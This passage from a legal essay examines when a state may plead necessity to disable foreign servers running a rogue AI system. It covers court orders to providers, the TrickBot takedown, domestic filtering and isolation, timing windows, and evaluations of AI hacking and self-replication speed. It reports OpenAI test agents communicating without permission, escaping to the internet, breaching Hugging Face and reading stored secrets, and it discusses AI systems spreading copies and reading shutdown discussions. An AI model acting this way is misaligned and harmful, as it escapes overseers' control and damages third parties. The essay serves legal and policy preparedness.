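The law is less clear when a provider has its headquarters in the acting state and the server in the host state. A judge in the acting state could order headquarters staff to switch the server off remotely. The host state could object by citing the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule permitting it. The acting state would reply that it exercised power only over a company at home, which then switched off its own machine.

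The host state could object that a server on its territory stopped because a foreign government wanted it to. It could also cite Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which a state is responsible for private conduct it has instructed. A compulsory order looks more like an instruction than a polite request by telephone does.

Governments and courts already act abroad through companies within their jurisdiction. The CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges American providers to hand over data in their control when they receive a valid order, even if they store the data in another country. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove certain websites from its search results worldwide. The court said Google could ask to have the order changed if complying would force it to break another country's law.

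Neither example goes as far as switching off a foreign server. A provider can hand over a copy of data while the original machine keeps running, and a website still works after Google removes it from search results. A shutdown causes a loss of functionality, which most Western governments treat as the threshold at which a remote cyber operation breaches sovereignty.

No tribunal is known to have decided this point. The answer should depend on whether the provider's contract with the customer and the host state's law already allowed it to stop the machine. If they did, the order overrides no decision by the host government and probably breaches no obligation. If the host state's law required the provider to keep the service running, the order would override that state's authority on its own territory, and the state would have a good claim.

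Even in that second case, the order would normally be a less serious breach than a break-in by a cyber unit, because the provider's engineers can stop one machine and restart it later. On the lesser-breach reading that the committee described in *Enron*, a state that could have used such an order could not rely on necessity to justify remote disabling.

An order can also fail for practical reasons. A local subsidiary may control the machines and answer only to local law. Amazon, for example, has built a European cloud and says only staff in the European Union can operate it. A judge may be able to issue a temporary order within hours, but only if government lawyers have most of the papers ready. If the provider is based in a third country, the acting state has no power over it and must ask the company or its government for help.

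### The TrickBot servers

In October 2020, Microsoft tried to shut down a criminal network called TrickBot through the companies that hosted its servers. Criminals used TrickBot to steal bank logins and let other criminals install ransomware. Microsoft said TrickBot had infected more than a million devices since late 2016, and feared it could disrupt the American election that November.

A federal court in Virginia authorised Microsoft and its partners to have hosting companies cut off the control servers and refuse to rent the operators new ones. The company also worked with hosting companies and internet providers in other countries. It published the results on 20 October:

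| Servers | Identified | Disabled by 18 October |
|---|---|---|
| Original servers | 69 | 62 |
| Servers the operators tried to add | 59 | 58 |
| Total | 128 | 120 (94%) |

The seven remaining original servers were infected internet-connected devices, such as routers, so there was no hosting company to contact. Microsoft said it could now find a new server, identify its host, choose the right legal procedure and disable the server in less than three hours. One provider had acted within six minutes of a notice.

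The American military had reportedly started before Microsoft. The journalist Brian Krebs wrote on 2 October that someone had sent infected computers false instructions that cut them off from their controllers, first on 22 September and again on 1 October. A week later *The Washington Post*, citing four American officials, reported that US Cyber Command had been running an operation against the network. If both reports concern the same campaign, it began two weeks before Microsoft filed its case on 6 October.

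The United States has not publicly pleaded necessity for that operation. If it did, a country with infected computers could object that Cyber Command acted before anyone had tried working through the hosting companies on this scale, and that Microsoft then disabled nearly all the servers without breaking into them. The objection would be strong, but the United States could answer that nobody knew in September how well Microsoft's approach would work.

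TrickBot survived until its operators closed it down in February 2022. Disabling 94% of the servers in a week is a good result against bank fraud, but it might achieve almost nothing against an AI system if each of the remaining eight servers held a copy that could shut down the power grid by itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and had meant to keep them off the internet. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the times below come from the companies, mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the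 incident.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI investigates an alert about the tests but lets them continue | |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds a compromised internal service, takes it offline and rebuilds it | 8 days after the first alert |
| 8 July, 00:06 | The agents reach the internet again | 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The agents obtain the first data from Hugging Face's production systems | 3 days after reaching the internet |
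| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action by the agents that Hugging Face could recover | 58 hours after the first data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, source unknown, and says it has told law enforcement | 3 days |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data | 1 day |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 2 days |
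| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | 7 days after the last recovered action |

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which used AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion, and its staff removed the agents without knowing whose they were. The time of the last recovered action comes from a timeline that Hugging Face published later, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The attack may already have been weakening, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why.

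The agents had worked through an outside application hosted by the cloud provider Modal. Modal said in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that the application belonged to a customer, who had left it open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. The models themselves ran on OpenAI's infrastructure.

If that application had been running on a server in another country, a state watching the attack might have been tempted to destroy the server. The agents would have lost a useful machine, but the models would have kept running and could have looked for another. OpenAI could have stopped the whole attack by ending its own tests, so destroying the server would not have met the "only way" condition.

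OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company made the connection. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI made its public announcement the next day, five days after Hugging Face's.

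A state in this position could not have guessed which developer to call. But only a few companies build the leading models, and the state could have sent them all the same list of server names, addresses and stolen credentials. OpenAI might well have recognised its own server on the list. Asking "Is this your model?" would have been much less useful, because OpenAI would probably have answered no in good faith.

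The acting state should also ask the developer to stop the model, not just repair the fault. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. The full shutdown took longer than the table shows. OpenAI reported it had shut down all work with that family of internal models by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

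Developers may respond faster in future. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to stop its agents, which in that time read 956 stored secrets in the company's own cloud systems. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If a developer can in practice stop a model within an hour, the acting state will have to contact the developer even when there is little time to act.

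### When the call does not work

Some hosting companies ignore complaints, and a few base their business on doing so. The acting state can then ask the larger networks that connect such a host to the internet to cut it off. In November 2008, two of these networks cut off McColo, a Californian host popular with spammers, after Brian Krebs had shown them evidence about its customers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once. A few days later, McColo found another connection. That network also cut it off within a few hours, but McColo's customers had used the time to move data to Russia.

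A complicit host may warn the customer. As with a government that might leak, the acting state needs evidence before it decides not to contact the host, such as earlier complaints after which the customer moved to another server. A bad reputation alone is weak evidence that the host would protect a system that might also damage the host's business.

Resellers can delay the notice. The registry may list a wholesaler that sold the capacity to a second company, which rented it to a third. If each takes four hours to pass on the notice, that adds up to twelve hours. The wholesaler can often disconnect the machine itself, so the acting state should ask it to do that as well as forward the notice.

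The customer on record may also be innocent. In July 2026, the agents used logins that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and kept files in the account of another company's customer for four days. It was also hard to tell who had set up the application they used at Modal. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July, after learning that an unknown third party had set up the application and given it the name of a known security test. A provider that waits to find out who is responsible may wait for weeks, so the notice should focus on what the machine is doing.

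The more providers are involved, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to act in time. If copies of the system are running with eight providers, and each has an independent 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. That may be far too low if a single copy can do the harm. Calling the providers is still worthwhile, because each one that acts leaves the state with fewer foreign servers to disable.

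Like a request to a government, a notice to the provider can leak to the AI system. Many providers routinely forward complaints to the customer, which in this case may be the system itself. The agents in July 2026 gained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where they might have read a discussion about shutting them down. The acting state should therefore ask the provider not to contact the customer, and to keep the matter out of email and chat until its staff have isolated the machine.

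The provider will want to know that the caller is genuine. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in the name of the police. A provider that insists on calling back through an embassy is therefore being sensible, and the acting state cannot treat this as a refusal. The state can avoid the delay by exchanging telephone numbers with the largest providers beforehand. If it never did so and verification takes longer than the time available, the provider's help was not available when needed, but the host state could argue that the acting state's neglect contributed to the emergency.

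## Filtering traffic and other defences at home

A state can defend itself on its own territory without help from the host government, the provider or the developer, any of which may refuse or not answer. It can block the AI system's traffic, and repair or disconnect the machines under threat. The host state will point to these measures early in the case, because the acting state needed nobody's permission to take them.

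Lahmann would require the state to use filtering and other domestic defences first, but only as long as they can repel the threat. A tribunal therefore has to know what each defence can do, how fast it works and what gets past it.

The host state can rarely object to these defences. Its companies may lose customers if the acting state blocks their addresses, but Article 35 of the International Telecommunication Union's constitution lets a member suspend international telecommunications if it immediately notifies the other members.

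### Blocking, redirecting and absorbing traffic

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden internet addresses. A router or firewall compares each packet of data with the list and drops any that match. An engineer can add an address in seconds, but getting it to every network in the country may take hours if the government has not arranged this beforehand. The AI system gets past the list by using an address that isn't on it.

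Network operators can also discard traffic at the border through "black-hole routing". One router sends the others a false route for traffic to the hostile server. The route leads nowhere, so infected machines at home can no longer reach the server. The false route spreads within minutes and sometimes goes too far. In 2008, Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube at home but accidentally announced the false route to the rest of the world, taking the site offline in many countries for about two hours. A system can avoid a black hole by relaying its messages through a popular service that nobody wants to block.

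Redirecting a domain name can stop malware before it connects to its controller. Malware often looks up the controller by name, and the company that manages the name can point it to a harmless machine, called a sinkhole. If that company is abroad, the acting state can still order internet providers at home to give their customers the harmless address. Most machines switch to the new address within minutes or hours, once their stored copies of the old one expire. Redirection does not affect malware that already has the controller's numerical address.

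In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, hackers whom American officials linked to Russia hid malware in a software update. Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder*, by Michael Schmitt, concluded that the United States could not plead necessity for an operation against Russia, partly because Microsoft had redirected a domain the malware used to receive commands to a sinkhole. Acting against Russia was therefore not the only means of dealing with the threat. Spáčil (2022), in *Plea of Necessity*, uses the case to show that technical measures at home can defeat the plea, and also gives the example of moving a service from damaged to working infrastructure.

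SolarWinds was an easy case, however, because the hackers had stolen information but destroyed nothing, and Schmitt doubted that an operation against Russia would have stopped them. They had also planted further back doors in about 40 organisations, and redirecting one domain would not necessarily close those. A tribunal might be less willing to accept a partial remedy if the same intruders were about to switch off the power.

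Some attacks only try to overwhelm a website or network with traffic. The usual defence is to spread the traffic over data centres in many places, which discard the junk and pass on genuine requests. It can start automatically within seconds if the owner has already signed up for it. In 2025, the network company Cloudflare reported blocking a flood of 29.7 terabits per second that lasted 69 seconds. The defence fails if the flood exceeds the available capacity or if the hostile requests look just like real ones. It also does not stop an intruder who needs only one successful login.

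### Repairing, isolating and working by hand

A patch closes the flaw that the attack is using. Installing one may take minutes, but somebody has to write it first, and a power station often cannot restart its control computers right away. In 2017, the WannaCry malware spread through hospitals and companies that had not installed a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

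Restoring backups can undo damage, but seldom quickly. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Even that depended on luck, because the only surviving copy of a vital directory was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the malware arrived. Backups are useless if the attacker has corrupted them, and they cannot repair physical damage such as a burst pipeline.

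Isolation is more promising for the power and water systems a state is most likely to be protecting. In July 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries published joint advice on it, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States as Australia's partners. The Australian agency's announcement, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, gives advanced AI as one reason for preparing. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that control physical equipment.)

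The advice describes how an imaginary electricity company could isolate its control systems in stages. The company first cuts off staff who work from home, and then remote access from inside its own offices. Next it closes every link between the office and control networks, and then the less important links to neighbouring utilities. Finally it isolates the control systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step.

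In Lahmann's view, a state with this kind of prepared plan should get the benefit of the doubt. No court has adopted that idea. It also has a practical difficulty, because private companies run much of the infrastructure and the company that has to carry out the government's plan may not have one of its own.

Disconnecting a prepared site can take minutes, but keeping the service running afterwards is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to develop the ability to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. If a power grid operator had reached this standard, remote disabling would be very difficult to justify, because the grid could keep running while the provider or the host state's police dealt with the servers. But ProcessOnline's *Critical industries need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore* points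 out that nobody can achieve this during an incident. The operator has to know beforehand which machines it needs and what each depends on.

Hidden dependencies can make isolation fail. For example, a control network may stop working because it gets its clock signal or staff logins from the office network. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss a dependency. Isolated computers also fall behind on patches, and staff may bring in malware on the USB sticks they use to transfer data. Isolation does not remove hostile software that is already inside. Some services cannot be isolated because they need the internet or have sites across the country. The advice for them is to strengthen the network boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly.

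An isolated system often needs people to do what the network did. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the electricity companies sent staff to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and restored supply within about six hours. This works only if there are enough trained people and the equipment still has manual controls. Some processes change too fast for a person to manage.

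### When the AI system keeps changing address

Whether a filter is good enough against a system that keeps changing addresses depends on how quickly the defenders block each address and how quickly the system finds another. If the defenders need ten minutes to notice and block each new address and the system needs two minutes to find another, the system is connected for ten minutes in every twelve, or 83% of the time. If the defenders need one minute and the system needs ten, it is connected about 9% of the time. Even that may be too often if one command can shut down the power grid.

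The acting state must also consider the opposite kind of list. Instead of blocking known bad addresses, a power company can accept traffic only from the few machines it needs to hear from. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for equipment that connects to an outside network. The AI system could not get past such a list by changing address. It would have to take over one of the approved machines, such as a maintenance contractor's laptop. An online bank with millions of customers could not use this kind of list for its public website. So an acting state may have a good argument that filtering could not protect its banks, but a poor one for its grid.

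### When it works through machines at home

A border filter cannot block traffic that never crosses the border. The system could take over thousands of home routers inside the acting state and attack from those. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the more general point that strong AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. In an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, participants advising a fictional president learned in the second round that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide.

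The strength of the necessity plea depends on what the domestic machines can do on their own. If they only pass on orders from a server abroad, the acting state may be able to cut the link with a black hole or a sinkhole. It can also use its own law to have the machines taken offline. If both measures would take too long, the state has a fair case for disabling the foreign server.

If each domestic machine runs its own copy of the system, disabling the foreign server would not protect the grid. The plea would fail because the operation could not avert the danger. The state would have to find the copies at home, which is hard but needs no excuse under international law.

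### When the harm does not arrive over the network

Suppose the system is helping a group in a third country to build a biological weapon. Filters, patches and backups in the acting state would not stop the group from getting its instructions, even if the state inspected every packet that crossed its border. The state would also have to consider measures at home other than computer defences, which may help. The police can arrest any members of the group who live in the acting state, and if the group needs materials from a domestic supplier, the government can stop the sale.

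The theft of computing power is harder to stop with defences at home. Suppose the system is breaking into customers' accounts at cloud providers in several countries and using them to run more copies of itself. The acting state can tell providers at home to close the stolen accounts and check new customers more carefully, but the system will keep growing elsewhere.

That growth does not yet threaten the acting state's grid or banks, and the host state will say that home defences can deal with an attack if one ever comes. The acting state needs evidence that an attack is coming and that the extra computing power would be enough to overwhelm defences that work today. If engineers can show, for example, that the country can absorb a flood of traffic from 1,000 machines but not from 100,000, it makes sense to stop the growth early. Without such evidence, the state is relying on a general fear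 that a bigger system is more dangerous. That may be true, but it probably does not establish a grave and imminent peril.

### When the defence does the damage

Home defences can be extremely expensive, but under the International Law Commission's commentary, expense alone does not excuse a state from trying them. Some defences, however, harm the interests the state wants to protect. For example, a government could stop an attack on its payment system by switching the system off, but that would also stop the payments.

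A 2019 Dutch government statement, quoted by CCDCOE, helps show how serious that injury has to be. The government said that necessity may be justified where "virtually the entire internet is rendered inaccessible" or financial markets suffer severe shocks, but not for mere "impediment or inconvenience". The Dutch were describing harm that a state suffers, not harm that it inflicts on itself. Still, if losing nearly the whole internet can be a grave peril, it would be strange to tell a government that it should have caused that loss itself.

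A state could defend itself against a system running at one foreign provider by blocking all of that provider's addresses for a day. Russia did something similar in 2018, when it tried to stop the messaging service Telegram by blocking more than 15 million addresses, mostly at Amazon and Google. Unrelated shops and services failed, and Telegram kept working. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, shops and government websites in several countries for most of a day. Both episodes were costly and annoying, but neither stopped a country from functioning. Such a block therefore remains an alternative to disabling the servers if it would work, although Russia's failure to stop Telegram is a reason to doubt that it always would.

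The second defence is to disconnect the country from the internet, which governments do fairly often. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier and Rosson, 2025) describes an increase from one shutdown in 2011 to 2,000 blackouts 15 years later. (Vermeer (2025) examined a global shutdown in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* and, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), concluded that it was nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences.) When Egypt cut itself off for five days in 2011, the OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million or more. The same step today would stop many card payments, deliveries and medical systems in a country that relies on foreign cloud services. A national shutdown may also breach the right to free expression, in which case it would not be a lawful alternative.

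The fairest rule is that a state must try a defence at home unless that defence would itself do grave harm to one of the state's essential interests. The tribunal should judge that harm by the standard it would apply if the AI system had caused it. A government then could not treat a one-day banking failure as grave when explaining why it could not disconnect its banks, but as minor when another state pleads necessity. This rule builds on Manton's view that an alternative is feasible only if it does not endanger another essential interest.

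| Defence at home | Likely harm to the acting state | Still an alternative, if it would work? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one server's address for a week | Almost none | Yes |
| Running the grid by hand for two days | Several hundred million euros | Yes |
| Blocking one provider for a day | Large losses; some services fail | Yes, unless hospitals or payments depend on that provider and the state cannot exempt them |
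| Disconnecting the country for ten minutes | Brief disruption | Probably |
| Disconnecting the country for a day | Payments, deliveries and some medical care fail | No |

The state has to apply this test to the mildest version of each defence that would work. If disconnecting twelve substations would be enough, it cannot reject isolation because of the harm that taking the whole country offline would cause. The substations may also need to be offline for only ten minutes if the provider has promised to close the account within five.

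The best objection is that this treats high cost as a reason to reject a lawful alternative, without calling it cost. Arimatsu and Schmitt hold that high cost, inconvenience and similar factors matter only if they "factually preclude" the lawful alternative, and a government that can disconnect its country is not precluded from doing so. The wording of Article 25 gives the objection some support. Switching off the payment system does not safeguard it, but disconnecting the whole country might well safeguard the power grid, even if it ruined the banks. Another awkward consequence is that the more a country depends on the internet, the fewer defences it would have to try before disabling somebody else's server.

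The acting state can answer that the commentary limits necessity to an "irreconcilable conflict" between an essential interest and an obligation. Sacrificing the banks to save the grid does not resolve that conflict, because an essential interest still suffers grave harm. This is a good answer, but no court seems to have ruled on it, and judges who followed Arimatsu and Schmitt strictly could reject it. A state that relies on the damage a shutdown would do should therefore also be ready to show, if it can, that the shutdown would not have stopped the AI system.

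## How much time there is

Setting up filters, calling the provider and requesting help from the host government all take time, and some take longer than the acting state has.

The host state's effort must also end early enough that, if it fails, the acting state still has time to disable the server itself. Suppose an attack on the power grid is due at noon, remote disabling takes an hour, and the host state promises to disconnect the server by 11.50. If the acting state waits and the host's engineers then cannot get into the building, nobody has time left to stop the attack. The acting state therefore needs to know by 11 o'clock whether the host has succeeded. That is the last safe start, the latest moment at which the state can begin its own operation and still finish in time.

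An alternative is therefore open if the state can reach the right person, get a decision and have the server disconnected before the last safe start. Let W be the window, D the time that remote disabling takes, and R a reserve in case the first attempt fails. An alternative that takes A hours is open if:

A ≤ W − D − R

No court is known to have used this test, but it follows from the requirement that an alternative really protect the interest. If the host has a 60% chance of success and the state can still fall back on an operation with a 95% chance, the combined chance is 98%, compared with 60% without the fallback. But if the alternative is almost certain to work, as when the host's engineer is already at the machine and ready to unplug it, the state should wait even past the last safe start, because it hardly needs a fallback.

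### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Engineers in the acting state think an AI system will cut off the power to a large region in about 12 hours, although it could happen after 6 hours or not until 24. Anyone who stops the system before then prevents the harm. Remote disabling takes one hour, and the cyber unit wants another hour in reserve. The provider and the host state need longer:

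| Step | Provider | Host state |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching someone who can act | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Checking the evidence and deciding | 1 hour 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Disconnecting the server and confirming it | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 3 hours | 10 hours |

Whether they are alternatives depends on which estimate of the harm is right:

| Harm arrives after | Last safe start | Is the provider an alternative? | Is the host state an alternative? |
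|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Hour 4 | Yes | No |
| 12 hours | Hour 10 | Yes | Just |
| 24 hours | Hour 22 | Yes | Yes |

The host state may object that the reserve only serves the acting state's comfort. But if each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall chance to 99%, which justifies reserving an hour. A five-hour reserve would be much harder to defend, because it would add less than another percentage point and would rule out the host state on the 12-hour estimate.

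These results assume that the acting state calls the provider and the host government at the same time. If it waited three hours for the provider before calling the host, the host would not finish until hour 13. That is too late on the 12-hour estimate, but the state could not blame the host for being slow. A duty to try other means first requires trying them before the remote operation, and the state can usually try several at once.

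The state can also ask several host states at the same time. If four of them need 2, 3, 5 and 11 hours to reply, it will have all the answers in 11 hours, instead of the 21 it would need if it asked them one after another. On the 12-hour estimate, three can disconnect their own servers by hour 10, leaving only the servers in the fourth country to be disabled remotely.

Even a temporary defence at home can give a slower alternative enough time to work. If the electricity company can run the threatened substations by hand for eight hours, the earliest harm moves from hour 6 to hour 14 and the last safe start from hour 4 to hour 12. The host state then has enough time to act, even on the most pessimistic estimate. So the acting state cannot dismiss manual operation just because the staff would be exhausted after eight hours.

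### Which estimate the state can use

The host state will argue for 24 hours, or at least 12, because the acting state has the burden of proof. The acting state will argue for 6. The text of Article 25 does not settle which figure to use. The commentary allows for some uncertainty about the future if the evidence clearly establishes the peril, but it does not address ranges. Lahmann reports Crawford's view that a state cannot be expected to know exactly how likely and how grave a peril is, and so must have some margin in judging it. This view helps the acting state a little, but does not specify how large that margin is.

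Always using the earliest estimate would be too generous to the state, which could rule out every alternative by citing one analyst who expects the harm very early. But the central estimate would be too strict, because if the harm is as likely to come before hour 12 as after it, a state that plans for hour 12 accepts roughly even odds of acting too late.

It makes more sense to ask how likely the harm is to arrive while the state waits. Suppose the engineers put the chance of harm by hour 6 at 5% and by hour 12 at 50%, and assume it rises steadily in between. The provider finishes at hour 3, when the chance that the power has gone is below 5%. The host finishes at hour 10, when it is 35%. A state can reasonably refuse to take that risk, even though the host would finish just before the central estimate of when the harm arrives. If the chance of harm by hour 10 were only 1%, the 6-hour figure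 would be a remote worst case, and the state should normally wait.

The estimate may also change during the emergency. At hour 4 the engineers might discover that the system has not yet reached the control network and needs at least 12 more hours. The last safe start then moves to hour 14, and relying on the host state is an alternative again. A state that decided at the start to act at hour 4 and never rechecked the estimate would have trouble proving that it had no other way.

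### Forty minutes and ten days

If the state has only 40 minutes, remote disabling as described would also be too slow, because it takes an hour. The plea would then fail because the operation could not have protected the grid, whether or not an alternative existed.

A state with a prepared operation might have more time. If its cyber unit can disable the server in 10 minutes and wants 10 in reserve, the last safe start is minute 20. The provider's three hours and the host's ten are still far too long. The state can try only what it can do almost immediately, such as blocking an address, opening a circuit breaker or calling a provider that has agreed beforehand to act on its word. Some providers can act that quickly, and one did so six minutes after a notice about TrickBot. The state should normally still telephone the host while its cyber unit gets ready, since a two-minute call does no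 harm unless the news might leak.

If the state in the original example has ten days, or 240 hours, it can safely wait until hour 238 to start its operation. The provider and the host both have time to act, and the state can try again if they refuse. It can send engineers to explain the evidence, ask a third government to intervene, or get a court order against the provider's head office. It can also try these options one at a time and see whether each fails. Britain had about this long with the *Torrey Canyon*. The ship ran aground on 18 March 1967, and the air force first bombed it on 28 March.

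Ten days is still too short for a formal request for legal assistance, which normally takes months. But a state that had ten days and says disabling the servers was its only option will have to explain what happened on each day.

### When a distant danger is imminent

A peril ten days away can still be imminent, though a host state might object that it is not. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice took "imminence" to mean immediacy or proximity, which goes well beyond possibility. But it added that a peril far in the future can be imminent if, at the relevant time, its distance makes it no less "certain and inevitable". "Inevitable" here must mean inevitable unless someone acts, because otherwise acting would be pointless.

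Hungary could not show that kind of certainty. The dangers from the upstream reservoir depended on how intensively the power station would run at peak hours, and the two governments had not yet settled the operating rules. In the river plain, the damage would have come mainly from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. The fear for Budapest's water was more pressing, but builders had already lowered the riverbed by dredging before 1980, so the dam was not the whole cause.

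Hungary's problem was therefore less that the peril was far off than that it was uncertain. An AI system might have planted code in a payment network that will erase the network's records in 30 days. If engineers have read the code and found the date, the peril is a month away but close to certain, and it can meet the Court's test. If analysts merely believe that the system may turn to sabotage once it has more computing power, the peril is uncertain, however soon the sabotage might happen.

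A distant peril can pass this test if it is certain, but it will usually fail the "only way" condition because there is time to try other means. The bank has 30 days to remove the code, and the host government has 30 days to answer. The acting state can satisfy both conditions only if the chance to prevent the harm will disappear long before the harm occurs.

This could happen with an AI system that is spreading slowly. Suppose it is running 40 copies, the number doubles every day, and providers, host governments and cyber units together can disable no more than 1,000 at once. There will be 640 copies after four days and 1,280 after five, so the system passes the limit after about 4.6 days. The window is therefore about 4.6 days, even if the attack is 30 days away.

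For self-defence, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would allow a state to act before an armed attack if the attacker is clearly committed to it and the state will otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. A tribunal could read imminence in Article 25 the same way, and for slow-spreading systems it probably should. Otherwise the state would have to wait until the peril was close in time, by which point nobody could prevent it.

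Growth alone does not prove that an attack is coming. The acting state also has to show that the growth will continue, and four doublings in four days are not enough to show that. Continued growth is doubtful if the system needs scarce chips. The host state could also argue that slowing the growth is an alternative to disabling the servers. If providers checked new customers more carefully and the copies then doubled every two days instead of every day, the window would grow from 4.6 days to 9.3, and a host that needs a week to decide would have time to act.

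There is a good argument for letting states act early. Disabling 40 servers intrudes far less than disabling 1,000, so making the state wait would lead to a bigger operation in more countries. But providers and host governments are also most likely to be able to deal with the copies when there are only 40. If a tribunal applies a looser test of imminence in such a case, it should look closely at whether the state used that early period to ask them to act.

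### How fast AI systems break in and copy themselves

The newest test results suggest that a state may often have little time. The best evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government. Two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted any way in. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a smaller, weakly defended network. It estimated that this easier attack, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

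GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the harder network. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-guarded electricity company should have more time than that. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, but that matters less here because a system that nobody controls may not have any.

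The gap between people and models can be much larger on a single task. The news site Digital Today reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to figure out how an unfamiliar program worked. The institute thought a human expert could take about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

A language model can also copy itself quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model needed 30 to 60 minutes to break into a machine and set up a working copy of itself. In one test, a small open-weight model spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had told the model where to find the targets. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be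 the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

These times affect how well the alternatives would work as well as how much harm is done. A provider that needs three hours would have switched off the Canadian machine only after a third copy was running in India, stopping one of four copies. The acting state's cyber unit would also fall behind if it needed an hour for each server. Speed is therefore a reason to disable servers remotely rather than call the provider only if remote disabling is faster.

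The success rates give a rough idea of how fast a larger group could grow. In a simpler test, the model that reached India produced a working copy in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. If a group started with 40 copies, and every copy, old or new, made one attempt an hour at that rate without running out of targets, the group would pass 1,000 after about 11 hours. At 6%, another model's success rate on the third machine in a chain, it would take about 55 hours. Growth would be slower if targets were scarce, but both times are well below the 4.6 days (about 110 hours) in the invented example.

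Meanwhile, the victim may not have noticed anything. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. That figure is getting old, and a grid operator with good monitoring ought to do much better, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Still, every hour before detection reduces the time left to respond. If a system as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra started at midnight and the company's staff noticed at 3 a.m., the system could control the network at 5.18 a.m. Allowing an hour to disable the servers remotely and an hour in reserve, the state would have to start by 3.18 a.m., 18 minutes after the staff noticed.

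A tribunal should give such results limited weight. They are good evidence that an attack within six hours is possible, so they support the early end of an estimate, particularly if the system uses the same model against a similar network. But they do not show whether this system is heading for the grid or how long it would need to do damage once inside, so the state needs its own evidence on both points.

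### Less time also means less evidence

The acting state may have very little time, which rules out most of the alternatives and seems to strengthen its plea of necessity. But its analysts then also have less time to find out whether the danger is real. The host state could fairly argue that a state with no time to make a telephone call could not have checked the evidence either.

Invented figures can illustrate how much an extra check can matter. Suppose one in ten alarms of this kind is genuine, and a 20-minute test is positive for 90% of genuine attacks and 10% of false alarms. Out of 100 alarms, 9 of the 10 genuine ones and 9 of the 90 false ones would test positive, so a positive result means a 50% chance that the attack is real. A second, independent test that is equally accurate but takes three hours would raise the chance to 90% if it were also positive.

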